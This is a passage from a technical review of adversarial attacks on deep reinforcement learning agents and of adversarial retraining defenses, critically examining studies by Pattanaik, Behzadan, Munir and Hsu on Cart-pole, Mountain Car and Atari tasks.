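Pattanaik and colleagues designed their attack to make the agent more likely to choose the action with the lowest Q-value. Huang and colleagues' attack makes the best action less likely, which can do the agent little harm. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 3.0, 2.9 and 0, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 51%, 46% and 2.5%. If the attack changes the Q-values to 2.9, 3.1 and 0, the best action's probability drops to 44%, and the agent switches to the runner-up, which is nearly as good. The worst action's probability also falls, to 2.4%.

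Pattanaik and colleagues instead use the loss

J_w = −log p(a_w),

where a_w is the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. The attacker lowers this loss, which raises the probability of a_w. Lin and colleagues had aimed at the agent's least preferred action nine months earlier, but with a slower, optimisation-based method.

Pattanaik and colleagues present a theorem that minimising J_w gives the optimal attack. The proof shows only that lowering −log p(a_w) raises p(a_w), the probability of the worst action, so the attack is optimal by their own definition of an attack. It does not show that one gradient finds the best perturbation, or that choosing the worst action at every step produces the lowest score over a whole episode. The theorem also assumes, as they state, that the agent's Q-values are close to correct.

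There is a practical difficulty as well. A DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, so raising the worst action's probability from 2% to 30% does nothing if another action stays on top. The attack therefore tries many perturbations and checks what the agent would do under each:

1. Compute the gradient of J_w at the true state s and scale it to length 1. Call the result d.
2. Draw a random step length t and form the candidate observation s − t·d.
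3. Find the action that the Q-network would choose if it saw this candidate.
4. Look up the target network's value for that action in the true state s.
5. Keep the candidate if this value is the lowest so far. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of draws, then show the agent the candidate that was kept.

The check in step 4 uses the true state because the action takes effect there. Suppose the values in a car's true state are −80 for driving left, −85 for coasting and −95 for driving right. A step of 0.01 leaves the agent driving left, a step of 0.02 makes it drive right, and a step of 0.04 makes it coast. The attack keeps the step of 0.02, even though 0.04 is larger, because driving right has the lowest value.

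The published pseudocode takes the perturbation bound ε as an input but does not use it in step 2, probably by oversight. Pattanaik and colleagues scaled the states to between 0 and 1 and bounded the length of the whole perturbation, whereas FGSM bounds the change to each component of the state. For retraining, they used 200 draws, with a bound of 0.03 on Hopper and 0.05 on Half-Cheetah. They do not give the bounds for the other two tasks.

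DDPG has no list of actions from which to pick the worst one, so the attacker follows the gradient of the critic's estimate, Q(s, U(s)), where U(s) is the actor's chosen action:

∇ₛ Q = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂U)(∂U/∂s)

The first term shows how the value would change if the machine really were in the altered state, which an observation attack cannot bring about. The second term shows how a changed observation would change the action and so its value. The direction is partly wrong because it includes the first term. The attack limits the effect of this error by checking candidates at the true state and keeping only those whose actions look bad there.

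### Which attack did the most damage

Pattanaik and colleagues compared four attacks on Double DQN agents in two small tasks: Cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and Mountain Car, where it drives a car up a hill. Their gradient-based attack lowered the score the most, followed by naive sampling, which adds random noise and applies the same check. Huang and colleagues' attack lowered it less, as did a version that followed the gradient for several steps and used the final point.

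The new loss can't explain the whole advantage. Cart-pole has only two actions, so making the best one less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely, and Huang and colleagues' loss and J_w give the same direction before any scaling. The repeated draws and the check probably matter more, since random noise with the check beat gradient attacks without it. An observation has four numbers in Cart-pole and two in Mountain Car, so random draws can search the area around a state quite thoroughly. They would be much less effective on the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent.

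The attack used for retraining computes one gradient and tries several distances along it. Zhang and colleagues later described it as a multi-step gradient attack, but that description fits the weaker version that followed the gradient.

Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked an agent that used radial basis functions in place of a deep network, computing each Q-value as a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on fixed points in the state space. This agent lost less of its score than the Double DQN. They suggest that deep networks with the usual activation functions are piecewise linear and may be "jerky", so a small change of state can flip the action, while the bumps interpolate smoothly.

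This is plausible, but the two agents differed in other ways. The radial basis agent typically has no replay memory or target network, and it trained for a different number of steps. The plots also set each agent's unattacked score to 1, so they don't show whether the more resistant agent played worse to begin with. The method is also not an easy substitute for a deep network. With three divisions per input, a full grid needs 81 basis functions for Cart-pole, and each further input triples the number.

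### The retraining loop

For retraining, Pattanaik and colleagues started with a trained agent and ran the following loop, shown here for Double DQN:

1. Reset the environment and read the true state s.
2. Run the worst-action attack on s to get the perturbed state s_adv.
3. Choose the action with the highest Q(s_adv, a).
4. Carry out this action. The environment moves on from the true state s and returns a reward and the next state.
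5. Update the network's weights "according to DDQN algorithm".
6. Go back to step 2 until the episode ends, then start a new episode.

The DDPG loop is the same, except that the actor chooses the action in step 3. The attack runs at every step, so its probability is 1. It uses the current networks, so the perturbations change as the agent learns. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, call this a co-trained adversary, unlike a constant one, which keeps attacking the original agent.

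For step 5, Pattanaik and colleagues do not specify whether the replay memory stores s or s_adv, or whether they also perturb the next state before using it in the bootstrapped target. Someone reimplementing the method would have to guess, and the choice determines whether the network learns from perturbed inputs at all.

Pattanaik and colleagues base their argument for the loop on robust control, which looks for a policy that performs well under the worst plausible conditions. One way to find such a policy is to maximise the average return over the worst few per cent of episodes. Earlier methods produced bad episodes by varying the physics. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second agent to apply disturbing forces to the machine. Pattanaik and colleagues argue that an equilibrium between two such learners is usually difficult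 to find, and that deceiving the agent into bad actions produces the bad episodes directly.

They promise to show that their training is equivalent to robust control, but they give no proof and, in their conclusion, leave the theoretical relationship to future work. The equivalence is not obvious, since an agent that does badly because it misread its sensors may learn little about how to handle a cart that is too heavy.

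### Tests on altered machines

Pattanaik and colleagues retrained Double DQN agents on Cart-pole and Mountain Car, and DDPG agents on Hopper and Half-Cheetah. They used the normal physical parameters during retraining, then changed them for testing. The parameters they varied included the mass of the cart and the length of the pole in Cart-pole, and the power of the engine in Mountain Car. Each result is an average over four random seeds, with 100 episodes for each setting.

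The retrained agents earned more reward than ordinary ones over a wide range of settings in all four tasks. The clearest example of where retraining helped is Mountain Car, in which the agent loses one point per time step until it reaches the goal, up to a limit of 500 steps. Retraining helped when the engine had just enough power to climb the hill and the agent had to use it well. It made no difference when the engine was too weak to climb, and when the engine was very strong, the car reached the goal easily without retraining.

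Pattanaik and colleagues presented the work in July 2018 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, as a three-page extended abstract. The abstract gives retraining results only for Mountain Car and Hopper. The Cart-pole and Half-Cheetah results are in the longer December 2017 paper.

The experiment fixes one problem with Kos and Song's test by controlling for extra training. Retraining lasted as long as the original training (50,000 steps on Cart-pole and 2 million on Half-Cheetah, for example), but Pattanaik and colleagues state that the ordinary agents in the comparison had the same total number of steps, so extra training alone should not explain the gains. Averaging over four seeds also avoids selecting the best agent, although the published colour maps don't show how much the seeds differed.

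The experiments still lacked a control group retrained on random perturbations. Mandlekar and colleagues had one, and on altered physics it gained much of the same benefit as adversarial retraining. A misled agent makes mistakes that take it to unusual states, and it can learn to recover from them, but random noise or random actions would also take it there. In some tasks the retrained agents did better even with the normal parameters, so they may simply have become better at the tasks overall.

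More importantly, Pattanaik and colleagues report no scores for the retrained agents under attack. They attacked the agents before retraining, then tested the retrained agents under altered physics. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the evaluation focused on environmental changes rather than perturbed states. The reported results therefore don't show whether retraining made the Double DQNs harder to mislead.

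### Changed physics and false readings

The missing test matters because an agent that copes well with altered physics can still be easily misled by perturbed observations. Altering the physics changes the effects of the agent's actions but leaves its observations accurate, so it doesn't show whether the agent can choose good actions when the physics is normal and the observations are false.

A Cart-pole policy that always pushes towards the side on which the pole is falling may work with many different masses and pole lengths, since the correct direction hardly depends on them. But when the pole is almost upright, a tiny error in the sensor reading can reverse the push. An attacker can keep reversing it until the pole leans so far that no perturbation within the bound can hide the lean. Conversely, a policy that ignores its sensors is unaffected by observation attacks, but it can't balance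 a pole of any length.

Altered physics and altered observations also have different mathematical forms. Zhang and colleagues describe altered physics with a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the true state and the environment picks the most harmful rule for moving to the next state from a set of possible rules. In their own model of observation attacks, the rule stays fixed and the attacker picks the most harmful observation from a set around the true one. Schott and colleagues add that a false observation directly affects one decision, though that decision may have lasting consequences, while a change to the dynamics can change the rest of the episode even if the agent's choices stay the same.

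An attack on sensor readings can also destroy information that the agent needs. A slightly altered Pong frame still shows where the ball is, but if a pole leans 0.01 radians to the left and the attack changes the reading to 0.01 to the right, the result looks like an ordinary state. Mandlekar and colleagues chose short state vectors partly because perturbing one gives another state that the machine could be in. Schott and colleagues warn that such perturbations may make a task unsolvable. Retraining cannot recover the true angle from that single reading, so the agent can at best choose actions that are safe for either angle.

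Later papers do not always distinguish perturbed observations from perturbed dynamics. Schott and colleagues list Pattanaik and colleagues' method under observation attacks, but also cite it as an example of how to set the strength of perturbations to the environment's dynamics. Pattanaik and colleagues changed the dynamics only in their tests, not in the attack itself.

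## December 2017: training a DQN on partly perturbed frames

Pattanaik and colleagues retrained Double DQNs under attack but did not report the retrained networks' scores under attack. Later the same month, Behzadan and Munir reported scores for retrained DQNs both with and without attacks in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*.

The December experiment tested whether a DQN could recover if an attacker altered only some of its frames during training. In the same researchers' January experiment, the attacker had altered every frame and the DQN kept losing, but the researchers now thought a real attacker was unlikely to manage that. They did not set out to test a defense, but the procedure still amounts to adversarial retraining because the DQN already plays well when the attack starts.

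### The attack during training

Each step of training under attack runs as follows:

1. The game produces an observation s.
2. With probability p, the attacker computes an FGSM perturbation δ from the Q-network's current weights and shows the agent s + δ. Otherwise the agent sees s.
3. The agent chooses an action based on what it sees.
4. The game moves on from the true state and returns the true reward.
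5. The agent stores the transition, including any altered observation, in its replay memory and trains on random batches from that memory.

As in the earlier retraining experiments, the agent has to learn from the true reward which moves work on altered frames.

The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the agent takes any action other than the one it preferred. The attacker does not need to know the rewards, the game's rules or how the agent explores. Outside a simulator, the attacker would have to deliver each altered frame before the real one arrives, by predicting the real frame, working faster than the agent reads the screen, or delaying the picture.

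The perturbation bound was 0.004, about one grey level in 255, which is far too small for a person to see. Huang and colleagues had often halved an agent's score with perturbations a quarter of that size.

Behzadan and Munir credit Kos and Song with the idea of perturbing each observation with a set probability. But Kos and Song timed their intermittent attacks by a fixed schedule or the critic's value, while Mandlekar and colleagues had perturbed time steps at random. The probability determines how much time an agent has to correct a mistake. On average, the agent sees four clean frames for every perturbed one at p = 0.2, but only one for every four perturbed ones at p = 0.8.

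Behzadan and Munir trained networks with the original DQN's design on Pong and Breakout. They started the attack when the average score was at or near its best, and tried p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. They ran each setting with two exploration methods, ordinary random actions and noise in the network's weights.

### Decline and recovery during training

At p = 0.2 and 0.4, the agent's average score over the last 100 games fell almost steadily to a minimum, then climbed back towards its best level. At p = 0.8 and 1.0, the score fell and did not recover before the run ended. The pattern was the same in both games and with both exploration methods.

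Behzadan and Munir call the minimum a phase transition point and conclude that a DQN can recover if the attack probability stays below some threshold. In their experiment, which used one perturbation bound and runs of limited length, the threshold was somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Behzadan and Hsu later proposed a threshold of 0.5 in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019). Behzadan and Munir's runs were probably long, since the example training commands in their published code, *rl-attack*, set 200 million steps for Breakout. Still, an agent that had not recovered by the end of a run might have done so later.

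The gradual decline doesn't by itself show that the network was unlearning the game. FGSM harms an agent immediately by making it choose bad moves, and a 100-game average makes even a sudden drop look gradual. The recovery is better evidence of learning, because the score rose even though the attacker kept computing new perturbations against the current weights.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that the turning point comes from the replay memory. When the attack starts, the memory holds only clean frames, so the training batches randomly sampled from it at first contain few perturbed ones. The agent can adapt only once enough perturbed frames have accumulated.

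This could explain why recovery takes time, but not why it fails at high attack probabilities. Suppose the memory holds one million transitions. After 250,000 steps, it contains about 100,000 perturbed observations at p = 0.4 and 200,000 at p = 0.8, so the agent at 0.8 should reach any required number in half the time. If a shortage of perturbed frames were the only obstacle, the agents at 0.8 and 1.0 would have recovered first.

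A shortage of clean frames is another possible explanation. Each stored transition contains two observations, s and s′. If the attacker perturbs each independently with probability p, both are clean in (1 − p)² of new transitions, which is 36% at p = 0.4 and 4% at p = 0.8. Behzadan and Munir could have tested these explanations by varying the size of the memory or the mix of frames in the training batches, but they did neither.

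### Clean scores after retraining

The agents trained at p = 0.2 and 0.4 played almost as well on clean frames as the original agent. Those trained at 0.8 and 1.0 played much worse.

The January paper did not include this test. The agents trained under the heavier attacks played badly even on unperturbed frames, so training had damaged the policy itself.

Behzadan and Munir suggest a reason why damage might spread in this way. If a perturbation is small enough, the features the network extracts from the altered frame can be indistinguishable from those of the clean one. Whatever the agent learns about altered frames, including mistakes, would then carry over to clean frames. This can only be a partial explanation, since FGSM works by making the network respond differently to the two.

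The following table sets the first two results beside the share of new transitions in which neither observation is altered:

| Attack probability p | Both observations clean | Score during training | Clean score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | Fell, then recovered | Close to the original |
| 0.4 | 36% | Fell, then recovered | Close to the original |
| 0.8 | 4% | Fell, no recovery | Much lower |
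| 1.0 | 0% | Fell, no recovery | Much lower |

Zhang and colleagues later tested an attack probability between 0.4 and 0.8, training DQNs with half of the frames under attack as a baseline for their own method. On clean frames, these agents averaged 10.1 on Pong, against 21.0 for an ordinary DQN, 25.4 on Freeway, against 34.0, and 1,126 on BankHeist, against 1,308. They could still play, but all three lost more than "almost as well" suggests. Zhang and colleagues also used Double DQN and sampled the replay memory differently, so the attack probability alone may not explain the larger loss.

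### Scores with every frame attacked

For the third measurement, Behzadan and Munir froze the agents and attacked every frame, again using FGSM with a bound of 0.004. The agents that had trained under attack scored higher than those that had not. An agent trained at p = 0.2 had seen mostly clean frames, so this test was much harder than its training.

Behzadan and Munir plot the scores but give no numbers. Zhang and colleagues summarise the Pong result as an improvement from −21 to −5 under attack, without saying which agent they mean. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. At −21 the agent loses every point, and at −5 it loses by about 21 to 16. The improvement is large, but the agent still loses to the game's built-in opponent, which a good DQN beats 21 to 0.

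These results help explain why descriptions of the paper differ so much. According to its title, attacks make an agent stronger, and at low attack probabilities the agents did become more robust with little loss of ordinary skill. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that putting perturbed states into the replay memory makes training unstable and the agent worse, which fairly describes the runs at attack probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0.

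The scores under attack cover only one attack at one perturbation size, whereas Kos and Song had varied the size between retraining and testing. Behzadan and Munir did not test the retrained agents with JSMA, which had succeeded every time in January. Zhang and colleagues later trained their own Pong agent with half the frames perturbed. When they attacked it with ten steps of PGD at 1/255, almost the same bound as Behzadan and Munir's, it lost every point.

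Behzadan and Munir also did not include a control in which agents were retrained on random noise of the same size, although Kos and Song had found that noise could help. They do not say whether the unperturbed agents in the comparison trained for as long as the attacked ones, so extra training may account for some of the gain.

The paper also does not report how many random seeds were used for each setting. The recovery appeared in two games and with two exploration methods, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but smaller differences between curves could easily be due to chance.

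### Random actions or noisy weights

Some of those smaller differences concern exploration. An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover a better one. The original DQN therefore takes a random action with some probability, which it lowers as training proceeds.

NoisyNet, a method from DeepMind, puts the randomness into the network's weights. Each weight in the fully connected layers, which come after the layers that process the image, has the form

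w = μ + σξ,

where ξ is random noise with mean zero, and training adjusts both μ and σ. With μ = 0.80 and σ = 0.10, a draw of ξ = −1.5 gives a weight of 0.65, and a draw of 0.5 gives 0.85. Different draws can put different actions on top, so the agent tries new things while still always taking the action with the highest value. Training can also reduce σ, which makes the agent explore less.

In the runs that recovered, the scores of the agents with random actions fell less before starting to recover, while those of the NoisyNet agents started to recover after fewer iterations. When every frame was attacked at test time, the agents with random actions scored higher than the NoisyNet agents in all cases.

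Behzadan and Munir suggest that the slower turnaround was an advantage, because the agent saw more perturbed frames and learned to handle a wider variety of them. They leave this for future work, though a simple test would have been to train the NoisyNet agents longer under attack and see whether they caught up. It is also unclear how much random exploration remained, since the attack began near convergence, when the probability of a random action is usually low.

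### The 2018 study of parameter-space noise

Six months later, the comparison gave the opposite result. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, proposed NoisyNet as a defense in its own right. They expected noisy weights to produce policies that generalise better and to make perturbations computed on a replica less effective.

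They trained four models for each of three Atari games, two that explored with random actions and two that explored with NoisyNet. The games were Enduro, Assault and one that the paper calls "Blackout", presumably Breakout. The attack was FGSM with a bound of 1/255, about the same as before. After 200 million training iterations, they attacked the agents in white-box and black-box settings.

In all three games, the attacks did less harm to the NoisyNet agents. Behzadan and Munir also repeated their January 2017 policy induction attack, which relies on a replica of the target. The ordinary DQNs got steadily worse in every game, while the NoisyNet agents declined less and were hardly affected on Assault.

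The 2018 paper cites the December one but does not discuss why NoisyNet had done worse there. The experiments differed enough that both results could be right. The December paper compared agents that had already trained under a white-box attack, whereas the 2018 test-time attacks targeted agents that had trained normally. The attack during training also changed from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the target's own weights and can account for the current draw of noise, which a black-box attacker can't learn from a replica.

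Chance is another explanation, since there were only two agents of each type per game, and the second may have served only as the attacker's replica. The example commands in *rl-attack* run black-box attacks this way, computing the perturbations on a second trained model.

The commands can train the replica with or without noise, and Behzadan and Munir do not say which kind they used in the black-box attacks on the NoisyNet agents. If it was an ordinary DQN, its training method matched that of the ordinary DQN targets but differed from that of the NoisyNet agents. Huang and colleagues had found that perturbations transfer less well between agents trained in different ways, so some of NoisyNet's advantage could have come from this difference in training.

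The study adds to the December result by showing that constant perturbation during training does not always ruin a DQN, at least when the perturbations come from a replica and the target has noisy weights. But Behzadan and Munir did not test whether the NoisyNet agents that survived this attack had become more resistant to perturbations at test time.

### The A3C agent that recovered

At p = 1.0, none of the DQNs in the December experiment recovered. Kos and Song had also perturbed every frame, and their A3C agent learned to play Pong well again. The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

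| | Kos and Song | Behzadan and Munir |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A3C | DQN |
| Replay memory | No | Yes |
| Network input | 42 × 42 pixels, one frame | 84 × 84 pixels, four frames |
| Perturbation bound ε | 0.001 or 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Source of perturbations | Current or earlier weights (not stated) | Current weights |
| End of retraining | When the agent played well again | After a limited run |
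| Every frame perturbed | Recovered | Did not recover |

The perturbation bound alone can't explain the different outcomes, because Kos and Song's larger bound exceeded Behzadan and Munir's. Input size may matter more. The DQN has 28,224 inputs and the A3C agent has 1,764, so FGSM can change 16 times as many values for the DQN. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that the possible shift in a linear score is proportional to ε times the number of inputs. That product is about 113 for the DQN and at most 9 for the A3C agent. The comparison is rough, since real networks are not linear and a network with more inputs may give each one less weight.

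A3C and DQN also respond differently to an attacked frame. If an attack cuts an A3C actor's probability of making the right move from 90% to 40%, the agent still makes that move fairly often and can learn that it earns reward. A DQN fooled by an attack makes the right move only if it happens to choose it while exploring.

The replay memory holds perturbations that FGSM computed against older versions of the network, so a DQN, unlike an A3C agent, trains partly on attacks that may no longer work against it.

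The studies also differ in length of training. Kos and Song tested an agent only once it was playing well again, so every agent they tested had recovered, and they mention no failed attempts. Behzadan and Munir report the failures they saw within a limited training run.

Neither group changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the comparison can't show that the DQN algorithm caused the failure. But the DQNs probably didn't fail because their frames lacked the information needed to play Pong. A change of one grey level leaves the ball and paddles plainly visible, and the A3C agent managed to play from frames perturbed by about that much.

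## 2019: the replay-memory analysis and guided exploration

Behzadan and Munir's DQNs had recovered from attacks on 20% or 40% of their frames, but not from attacks on 80% or 100%. In June 2019, Behzadan and Hsu tried to explain this difference using the mix of clean and attacked transitions in the replay memory. They concluded that a DQN can recover only if the attack probability is below one half. They also proposed a more efficient way to harden a DQN, in which the agent sometimes makes bad moves on purpose.

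### The error from a mixed memory

The analysis assumes that every attack succeeds. With probability p, the attacker alters an observation so that it looks like another state of the game and the agent picks a different action. When a stored transition starts with state s, the agent was therefore either in s or in another state that the attacker disguised as s.

Suppose s is the state in which a pole leans slightly to the left. A clean transition records what happened when the pole leaned left and the agent pushed left to catch it. In an attacked transition, the pole may have leaned right while the agent saw a left lean and pushed left, which tipped it further right. The replay memory then stores this result as if it had followed from a left lean.

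Let V be the expected return from a state under the current policy. The training target is T = r + γV(s₁) for a clean transition, where s₁ is the state that follows s, and T′ = r + γV(s₁′) for an attacked one, where s₁′ follows the disguised state. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the current estimate. If a share q of the stored transitions starting with s are attacked, the expected error is

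E[error] = qT′ + (1 − q)T − V(s) = [T − V(s)] + q(T′ − T).

The term in square brackets is the error with a clean memory, so the attack adds a bias of q(T′ − T). With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99, and next states worth 50 and 20, T is 50.5 and T′ is 20.8. The bias is −5.9 at q = 0.2 and −23.8 at q = 0.8.

The published formula instead weights each target by the probability of drawing that kind of transition from the whole memory. These weights sum to the probability of drawing any transition starting with s, which is usually tiny, while V(s) keeps its full weight. Taken literally, the formula therefore gives an error close to −V(s) even without an attack. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the version above.

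The formula also omits transitions with a clean first observation and an altered second one, which make up 24% of new transitions at p = 0.4 if the attacks are independent. The bias is an error only relative to the unattacked game. While the attack continues, a pole that appears to lean left may actually lean right, and an accurate estimate has to account for that.

### From a shrinking bias to one half

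For the bias to shrink during training, Behzadan and Hsu require that the probability of drawing a clean transition starting with s keeps rising:

pᵢ₊₁(clean, s) > pᵢ(clean, s), where i counts training iterations.

They then state that, for an untargeted attacker and uniform sampling from the memory, this reduces to

pᵢ₊₁(clean, s) > p for every state s,

which they interpret as p < 0.5. They do not show the steps in between. Presumably the reasoning is that the clean share of the memory settles at about 1 − p, and 1 − p is greater than p when p is below one half.

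But the two conditions are different. One requires the clean share to rise, and the other requires clean transitions to outnumber attacked ones. If p is constant and the memory starts out clean, the clean share never rises on average. After n steps under attack, a memory of N transitions has an average clean share of 1 − pn/N until n reaches N, and 1 − p from then on. For the 50,000 transitions in their experiments, this gives:

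| Steps under attack | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 92% | 84% | 80% |
| 25,000 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The probability of drawing a clean transition can still rise for one state if the agent visits it more often. It can't rise for every state at once, because these probabilities add up to the clean share of the whole memory. The original condition therefore fails at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, so it can't explain why only some agents recovered. It could hold if attacks became rarer over time, so that clean transitions replaced attacked ones.

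One half isn't a special value of q in the bias formula either. In the example, the bias is −14.6 at q = 0.49 and −15.1 at q = 0.51.

A threshold of one half does matter in a special case, although Behzadan and Hsu do not make this argument. Suppose the agent sees the pole leaning left, and the correct push is worth 50.5 and the wrong push 20.8, whichever way the pole really leans. If 40% of such observations are false, pushing left is worth 0.6 × 50.5 + 0.4 × 20.8 = 38.6 on average, and pushing right is worth 32.7. Pushing right becomes the better choice once more than half of the observations are false. This threshold assumes that both mistakes reduce the value by the same amount. If wrongly pushing right were worth 40 instead of 20.8, the switch would come at about 26%.

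The assumption of uniform sampling is also doubtful. The paper's settings list prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often. If each attacked transition were twice as likely to be drawn as a clean one, a memory with 40% attacked transitions would produce batches that were about 57% attacked. But these settings may not apply to the retraining runs, since they specify 100,000 training steps and the plots run past 300,000.

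### The Cart-pole runs

Behzadan and Hsu tested the threshold on Cart-pole, where the agent earns one point for each step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 500. They let a DQN reach its best performance, then attacked it at the same four probabilities as in the Atari experiments. The score recovered quickly at 0.2 and 0.4, but at 0.8 and 1.0 it had not recovered by the end of the plots, around step 320,000.

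These results fit a threshold of 0.45 or 0.75 as well as they fit one of 0.5. They would also fit if there were no threshold and recovery took longer as p rises. Runs at 0.45 and 0.55 would have tested the prediction directly. The paper doesn't specify how the attacker computed the perturbations, how large they were or how many agents each curve represents. It also gives no clean scores after the attack.

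The scores at p = 0.8 and 1.0 peaked briefly early on, which is the best evidence that the replay memory matters. Behzadan and Hsu attribute this peak to clean transitions still in the memory when the attack began. The effect ended about 50,000 steps later, which is how long it takes to overwrite all 50,000 stored transitions. As the table shows, even the agent at p = 1.0 still trains mostly on clean transitions after 10,000 steps, but it has none left after 50,000.

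The timing supports a role for the replay memory, but not the idea that the effect ends when clean transitions fall below half of the memory. They fall below half after 31,250 steps at p = 0.8 and 25,000 at p = 1.0, well before the reported end of the effect. The network may need time to respond, however, so the timing does not rule out such a threshold. Repeating the runs with a memory half the size would have shown whether the peak also ended after half as many steps.

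### Bad moves as training

Behzadan and Hsu also object that adversarial training is inefficient. They criticise "blanket perturbation", in which the attack is equally likely in every state, because a mistake does much more harm in some states than in others. For example, a wrong push may be harmless while the pole is upright but bring it down when it is already close to falling.

The criticism fits Pattanaik and colleagues, who attacked at every step. Behzadan and Hsu also appear to include Pinto and colleagues, but the criticism fits them less well because their second agent learned which forces to apply in each situation. The success of Lin and colleagues' well-timed attacks supports the premise.

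The proposed alternative, adversarially guided exploration, changes how the agent explores. It explores as often as an ordinary DQN, with a probability called the exploration rate, but instead of choosing uniformly at random it draws the action from these probabilities:

ζ(s, a) = exp(D(s, a) / exploration rate) / Σ exp(D(s, b) / exploration rate), where the sum runs over all actions b.

D(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) measures how much worse action a is than the best one, so the softmax gives the worst action the highest probability. The maximum is the same in every term and cancels, leaving a softmax of −Q(s, a) divided by the exploration rate. This reverses the sign in Boltzmann exploration, a standard method that favours high-valued actions.

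For example, take a state where pushing left has a Q-value of 10 and pushing right has a Q-value of 9:

| Exploration rate | Exploratory moves that go right | All moves that go right, guided | All moves that go right, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 44% | 25% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 5% |

At low exploration rates, guided exploration in a two-action game is almost the same as ordinary exploration at twice the rate. The paper does not include a control agent with a doubled exploration rate, which a fair test on Cart-pole would have needed.

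The method also does little about blanket perturbation. The exploration rate is the same in every state, and the formula only decides which action the agent tries when it explores. At a rate of 0.02, the lowest in the paper's settings, a gap of 0.1 between two Q-values sends 99.3% of exploratory moves to the worse action, so the agent makes deliberate mistakes almost as often where they are harmless as where they are harmful.

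With more than two actions, the method can also leave some of them almost untried. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 8 and the exploration rate is 0.1, the middle action gets only about one in 22,000 exploratory moves. If the network has underestimated that action's value, training will hardly ever correct the error. Behzadan and Hsu intended the method to keep trying every action while becoming greedy in the long run, but trying an action this rarely is not much use in practice.

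Guided exploration avoids the mixed-memory bias. The published algorithm has no step that alters an observation, so when the agent makes a bad move, it stores the true state and the true result. This gives it practice at recovering from mistakes. But the network never trains on a perturbed input, so it has no direct way to learn to choose the same action when its observation changes slightly. The 2020 survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless lists the method under adversarial training.

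### The test against a learned attacker

To evaluate guided exploration, Behzadan and Hsu used an attacker that was itself a DQN. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, describe how it works:

1. The attacker sees the true state and the action that the target agent is about to take.
2. It either does nothing or makes the target take the action with the lowest Q-value.
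3. Each intervention costs the attacker one point.
4. At the end of the episode, the attacker gains the difference between the maximum score and the target's score.

The attacker thus learns to do as much damage as possible with few interventions. Its measures of success are the number of interventions and the adversarial regret, which is the score the target loses because of the attack. A more resilient agent should lose fewer points and take more interventions to defeat.

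An ordinary DQN did badly on both measures, losing 491.15 of its 500 points at test time to an average of 6.95 interventions, so the pole fell after about nine steps. An agent trained with A2C, a relative of A3C, lost 488.16 points to 8.71 interventions. The two agents differed much more when the attacker was limited to five interventions. The DQN then lost 462.5 points and the A2C agent lost 224.

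Most interventions came in the first steps of an episode. Behzadan and Hsu take this as evidence against the assumption, which they attribute to Lin and colleagues, that attacks work best near the end. But in an episode of only nine steps, the beginning and end are close together.

For the agent trained with guided exploration, Behzadan and Hsu claim that the attacker achieved a lower regret and needed more interventions than against an agent trained with ordinary exploration. They give no final figures, only two plots of the attacker's training, with these axis labels:

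| | Ordinary exploration | Guided exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 380 to 480 | 450 to 490 |
| Interventions per episode | 10 to 50 | 7.5 to 25 |
| Attacker's training steps | 0 to 160,000 | 0 to 100,000 |

If anything, the axes suggest the opposite of the claim. The regret scale for the guided agent starts and ends higher, and its scale for interventions goes only half as far. The axes show only the range each curve covers, so the claim could still be true of the final values. But the attacker apparently did more damage to the guided agent in its weakest phase than to the ordinary agent in the same phase.

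Behzadan and Hsu also point out that the attacker converged after around 90,000 steps against the ordinary agent but had not converged after 100,000 against the guided agent. This difference is small given that each result appears to come from a single run. The plot for the guided agent stops at 100,000 steps, and the attacker might have converged within a few thousand more.

The claim that guided exploration needs fewer training samples rests on comparing an agent learning Cart-pole without an attack to a trained agent recovering from one, which are different tasks. The paper doesn't test an adversarially retrained agent against the learned attacker, so it can't show that guided exploration gives equal robustness for less training. The abstract also mentions a comparison with parameter-space noise, but the paper reports no results for it.

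Behzadan and Hsu did not test guided exploration on Atari frames or against FGSM. The learned attacker is no substitute, because it chooses the target's action directly and always succeeds. Their test therefore measures how well an agent survives wrong moves, while FGSM tests how easily a small change in the input can cause them. If two networks had the same Q-values on clean observations, the learned attacker would treat them the same way, even if a change of one grey level could mislead one and no small perturbation could mislead the other. Behzadan and Hsu designed the benchmark this way to separate an agent's sensitivity to wrong moves from weaknesses in how its network represents the input.

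## Why the classifier recipe fits Q-learning badly

A perturbed frame can affect a DQN's training in three ways. It can change the action the agent takes, the next observation, which the algorithm uses to compute the target, or the current observation, whose value the update adjusts. Adversarial training of a classifier involves only the third. Behzadan and Hsu treated an attacked transition as a single kind of bad data. Behzadan and Munir's December experiment combined all three effects, so it could show that training failed at high attack probabilities but not which effect was responsible.

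### Three ways into one update

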